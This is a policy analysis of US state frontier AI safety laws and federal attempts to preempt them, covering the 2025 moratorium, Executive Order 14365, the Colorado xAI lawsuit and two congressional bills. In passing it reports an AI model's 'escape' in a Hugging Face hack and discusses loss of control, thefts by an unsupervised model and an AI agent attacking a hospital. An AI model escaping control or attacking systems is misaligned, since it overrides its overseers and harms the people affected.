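CSIS is more hopeful and describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. This has already happened to some extent, since the draft Great American AI Act borrows the core duties in the state laws.

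But the states can't be very good laboratories if their laws also work as a national standard. Suppose Congress wants to know whether a 72-hour deadline produces better incident reports than a 15-day one. If every developer works to 72 hours and sends the same report to all the states, nobody will learn what companies would have done with 15 days. The audit has the same problem, since there won't be a comparable group of large developers that Illinois doesn't cover. Congress could only compare companies' behavior before and after 2028, when much else will have changed too.

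The states can still test how well different agencies use the same information. If California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator and the two Illinois offices all receive the same report, and only one asks the company a useful question within a week, Congress will have some evidence about which kind of agency should house a federal office.

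## Attempts in Washington to override state laws

Only Congress can reliably override the three frontier laws, and by early December 2026 it had not done so. President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, using lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies, and his administration has also lobbied state legislators. A court could strike down a frontier law that violated the Constitution, but no court appears to have ruled on any of the three yet.

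### Floors and ceilings

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above state law, but Congress can choose how much to restrict the states. It can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from requiring more.

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report incidents and didn't require audits. If that law were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its yearly audit, but a ceiling would override both. A ceiling could also be stricter than all three state laws, for example with a 24-hour deadline and two audits a year, but the states couldn't fill any gaps in it.

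Courts decide which state laws a federal law displaces mainly by looking at the words Congress chose. CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* gives the example of *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining despite the federal Atomic Energy Act. A federal AI law could likewise leave many state AI laws in force, so a bill's preemption clause deserves as much attention as its safety rules.

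### The moratorium and the 2025 defense bill

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if every provision affects federal spending or revenue. Senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

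No frontier law was in force at the time, so the moratorium would mainly have affected future ones. California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it until 2035. Other kinds of law were at more immediate risk. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, looked at five areas of law, including children's online safety, and assessed which enacted laws the moratorium might void.

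Under the moratorium, Congress would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) puts it in *Congress Should Do Something*. That made the moratorium easy to oppose, even for people who wanted a single national rule.

By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Republican leaders considered attaching the language to the defense bill, which is attractive for this purpose because Congress passes one every year and few members want to vote against it.

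Republicans dropped the proposed block on state AI laws from the defense bill in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The opponents included state lawmakers from both parties, unions, faith leaders and parents.

### Executive Order 14365

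Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The grounds it can use include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).
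- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

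The FCC instruction bears most directly on the frontier laws, because they consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. The order also required the president's advisers to draft legislation that would not override state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI. It made no such exception for frontier safety laws.

None of this cancels a state law. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, but not executive orders. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, who can use only the powers that Congress or the Constitution has given them. Even if the order had declared SB 53 void, Cal OES could have kept collecting reports and the California attorney general could still have sued.

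A federal agency's regulation can displace state law, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio. The commission would have to persuade a court that this authority includes deciding what an AI company publishes about a model's ability to help build weapons, and that argument seems weak. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the FCC's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

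Funding conditions have a similar limit. Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly, but an agency generally can't add conditions that Congress didn't authorize. Even a valid condition would leave the state law in force, and California would have to choose between keeping SB 53 and taking the grant.

The order has had modest results. Commerce still hadn't published its list in spring 2026, well after the deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order.

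The threat of federal opposition may still discourage states from legislating. In early 2026 the White House opposed Utah's AI Transparency Act, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have made large developers publish safety and child-protection plans. Utah has not enacted a frontier law, though the bill may have failed for other reasons. A Republican legislature does have more reason to listen to a Republican president than the Democratic legislatures of California and New York do.

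In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. Obernolte and Trahan's later draft bill also used development to separate what states could regulate from what they could not.

### The Colorado case

The administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, would have required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", such as hiring software that unfairly rejects older applicants. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, before the law took effect.

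The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed the same day to hold off enforcing the law. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the Justice Department's intervention and the pause in enforcement within hours (Cole, *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). The parties had pointed out that state legislators might soon change the law, and a magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties until 14 days after any decision on a preliminary injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*).

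The legislators replaced the law, removing the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and moving the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The administration got much of what it wanted without a ruling on whether the old law was constitutional. But Colorado politicians had been arguing about that law since 2024 and might have weakened it anyway.

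The case is a poor guide to how the frontier laws would fare in court. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not require companies to adjust a model's treatment of any racial or other group, so the equal-protection argument does not apply to them. A challenger would have to rely on the Commerce Clause or the First Amendment. No one seems to have sued over any of the three laws so far. That may be partly because the frontier developers endorsed or accepted them, and because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

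### Interstate commerce and compelled speech

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state law may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than its local benefits justify.

A developer could argue that SB 53 regulates activity all over the country. If a company trains a model in Tennessee and tests it in Texas, California still requires it to publish how it ran those tests. The Illinois law is more open to this argument, because its incident rules don't require any connection to the state. In the earlier example of an AI agent attacking a hospital in Munich, Illinois would require a report even if nobody in Illinois had used that model.

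The states have a good answer in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge and refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The frontier laws apply equally to local and outside companies, and California's falls most heavily on companies based there. Duplicate filings, at a rough estimate of $220,000 a year, are also a small burden compared with the risk of mass casualties.

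The First Amendment argument is probably more dangerous for the states, because the amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, but they are stricter when a state makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California decided that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

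A developer might compare its safety framework to those reports, since it has to explain what it considers a dangerous capability and how much risk it will tolerate, and people disagree sharply about both. California would reply that most of the required content is factual, such as which tests the company runs, who approves a release, and what the results were. A statement that a model failed a biological weapons test is much closer to a product warning than to a view on hate speech. Confidential incident reports look even safer, since companies file private reports with regulators all the time.

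In March 2026 a ruling favored the states when a federal judge declined to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI challenged it partly on First Amendment grounds. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) describes the law as "upheld", which overstates a preliminary decision. A court could also approve AB 2013 and still object to parts of SB 53, because a list of data sources contains less opinion than a safety framework.

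Neither argument would likely invalidate an entire frontier AI law, because a court could strike down the requirement to publish safety frameworks and leave the incident reporting and whistleblower rules in place.

### What the Great American AI Act would trade

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft was the first serious proposal to replace state duties with federal ones. Obernolte had supported the moratorium but accepted binding safety rules, and Trahan agreed to a three-year limit on state laws even though she favored more oversight of AI.

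Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the federal duties closely track those in the three laws. They use the same compute and revenue thresholds, but the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is stricter in several places besides its requirement for twice-yearly audits.

Its definition of a critical safety incident covers any theft of a frontier model's weights, any failure of the measures that reduce a model's risk, and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face hack if at least one of the models involved was above the compute threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also drops the requirement of a single incident, so many separate thefts by an unsupervised model could qualify together.

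Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that went 90 days without publishing a framework could owe $90 million, whereas California's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for frameworks and update key definitions by regulation. It could lower the compute threshold to cover efficient new models without waiting for Congress. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this power would make the federal rules much more informative than California's, which let xAI comply with a bare-bones framework.

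States would keep a role in enforcement. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a system in which state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' confidential reports and to enforce the federal standard. For audit violations, the draft lets them seek court orders as well as fines, which SB 53 doesn't. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. The federal government could therefore protect a company by filing a weak case to hold up a strong state case.

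### How the draft would treat the three laws

The preemption clause forbids any state to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The clause does not preempt state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, generally applicable laws, or remedies under judge-made common law.

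Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call points out that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the language "could" preempt the three laws. That caution is sensible because they regulate companies both before and after deployment.

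| State rule | Likely result under the draft's wording |
|---|---|
| Framework's thresholds and pre-release tests | Displaced |
| Transparency report | Unclear: due at deployment, but describes earlier tests |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Unclear: depends on what counts as deployment |
| Reports of incidents after release | Probably kept |
| Illinois audit | Displaced at least where it covers pre-release work |
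| General consumer protection and nuisance law | Kept |

The draft creates some of this uncertainty by defining deployment twice. Its safety rules define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but its preemption section requires only that the model be made "available for use". A state could therefore argue that a company deploys a model as soon as its own engineers start using it for ordinary work. On that reading, states could keep requiring the summaries of risk from internal use, which the sponsors surely did not intend.

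California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses of every kind and the draft expressly protects generally applicable laws and common-law remedies.

Bullock doubts that a court would read the clause as narrowly as a state might hope. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a court could strike down a state law on releasing AI models if a company could comply only by changing how it trained them.

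That reading would also void laws outside frontier safety. Bullock expects the draft to displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013, and the law that replaced Colorado's SB 205. The draft might also displace state rules on the safety of children's chatbots, if companies could satisfy them only through training. He would accept federal frontier rules that replaced only the three state frontier laws. He judges the draft as written to be worse than no law, though he calls its safety provisions the best proposed in Congress so far.

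### Why it met opposition

Industry, labor and civil society groups all objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

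By that test, the draft does reasonably well on frontier safety and badly on everything else. It contains no protections for children, and it could void state laws that protect them. A spokesperson told The Daily Signal that Obernolte wanted to address child safety in separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Parents' groups had little reason to give up existing laws in return for a separate bill that might never pass. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had a rival bill with strict safeguards for children.

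The draft also protects some whistleblowers less than California's law does. It covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but it protects only people who report violations of federal law. A safety researcher who warned that a legal model could cause a catastrophe would not be protected. Trahan's office has signaled that it might change this.

The three-year limit was a concession to the states, and Trahan's office says it would force Congress to stay engaged. But the draft's audit rules would also expire after three years. If the draft became law in March 2027 and Congress did nothing further, the federal audits would end in March 2030 and Illinois could again enforce its own audit rules, unless it had repealed them. Companies that had built their compliance around the federal rules would then have to switch back to Illinois's.

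### The FRONTIER Act

The six sponsors responded to some of these criticisms with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face hack. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Republican Erin Houchin, who cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her colleague Scott Franklin said the bill ties coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development, which would help cover well-funded laboratories that have little revenue.

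The bill would let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). No state law includes this power. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

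Its preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so most laws on chatbots, children and hiring should be unaffected. The clause does cover the subject of the frontier laws, however, so California, for instance, could not add a duty to report hacks that injure nobody. It is harder to tell from the sponsors' summary whether the word "new" would exempt duties already in force.

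ARI still opposed the bill as written, objecting that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for federal audits would take years to develop. Incident reporting has a similar but shorter gap. PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes legislation, reports that the government would have 180 days to set up a confidential reporting system. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and displaced state reporting rules that day, the federal replacement might not be ready until 28 August. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent was working.

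LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

House proposals in November 2026 took the opposite approach and would let states keep stricter laws.

| Measure | Progress | Floor or ceiling | Effect on the three frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Senate removed it | Ceiling, with no federal safety duties | No enforcement for ten years |
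| Executive Order 14365 | Signed December 2025 | Neither | No direct effect; invites lawsuits and funding threats |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on development rules for three years | Displaces much of them; general state law survives |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk duties, with no end date | Blocks new state duties; fate of existing ones less clear |
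| House proposals | November 2026 | Floor | Stricter state duties remain |

If federal law set only minimum requirements, Illinois could keep its audit requirement and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, unless the federal rules were stricter. California could also continue to tighten its law.

### The case for one national rule

Federal agencies can compare a company's test results with classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which no state can do. They also have long experience writing technical regulations. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for the federal AI standards center, CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million. Bullock thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complicated audit program for companies in other states, however well its statute is written.

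Without a federal law, officials in Washington will still act when they get worried, but they will improvise. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The department used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no hearing first. A federal statute could set out when the government may restrict access to a model and how a company can object.

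These are strong arguments for federal duties, but they don't show that Congress needs to stop states from requiring more. CAISI could test models and write regulations while Illinois continued to require its audit. Uniform paperwork would save too little to justify preemption on its own.

The better argument for a federal ceiling is that a state ban on risky releases, like the one in SB 1047, could stop people in other states from using a model, which a disclosure rule rarely does. If California forbade a release that federal experts had approved, a company might hold the model back everywhere, and state officials would have overruled the federal government on a question of national security. Congress could prevent that by reserving release decisions for itself and leaving disclosure, audits and whistleblower protections to the states.

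There is also a political argument for a federal ceiling. Obernolte agreed to binding safety rules as part of a bargain that limited the states. If Republicans will vote for a federal law only in return for preemption, a bill without it may not pass.

### The case for state action

Three states passed frontier AI laws while Congress rejected one moratorium on state regulation, dropped its successor and left the FRONTIER Act in committee. A federal ceiling on state rules would take the power to fix mistakes away from state legislatures that have recently used it and give it to Congress, which has not.

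This matters more in AI than in most subjects because the rules go out of date quickly. The compute threshold looked sensible in 2025 but was missing advanced models a year later. Bullock's main objection to the June draft is that it would block state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the dangers may be greater and voters more willing to support strict rules. He fears a framework adequate for 2026 could become permanent.

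The Commerce Department could keep a federal law current through regulation, but only if it wanted to. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. The administration as a whole has become more worried since Mythos, and in June it set up voluntary government testing of new models, but its views could change again. State enforcement protects against a federal regulator losing interest. Attorney General Bonta, for example, didn't need a federal agency's permission to start California's investigation of OpenAI.

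State action also puts pressure on Congress, because companies that might be content with no rules have a reason to ask for federal ones once several states have passed their own. If the three states had waited, the June draft would have had much less state law to draw on, and its Republican sponsor would have had less to bargain for.

On the evidence so far, a federal ceiling would be defensible for state duties that federal law matches or exceeds, once the federal duties are in operation. The ceiling in the June draft is too broad, and the one in the FRONTIER Act would start too early. A floor avoids both problems but gives Republicans who want preemption little reason to vote for it.

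### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), the change won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A broad federal limit on state laws, like the moratorium, now looks very unlikely to pass. But Trump can veto a bill that leaves states free to go further, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. WLF argued in June, when Republicans still held Congress and the White House, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and divided government makes compromise even more necessary.

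The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires then. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed, Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

The yearly defense bill is therefore the outgoing Republican majority's last obvious chance to limit state AI laws. The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions. None of their titles mentions AI or state law, but the ninth is called "Other Matters", so the titles don't rule out a preemption clause.
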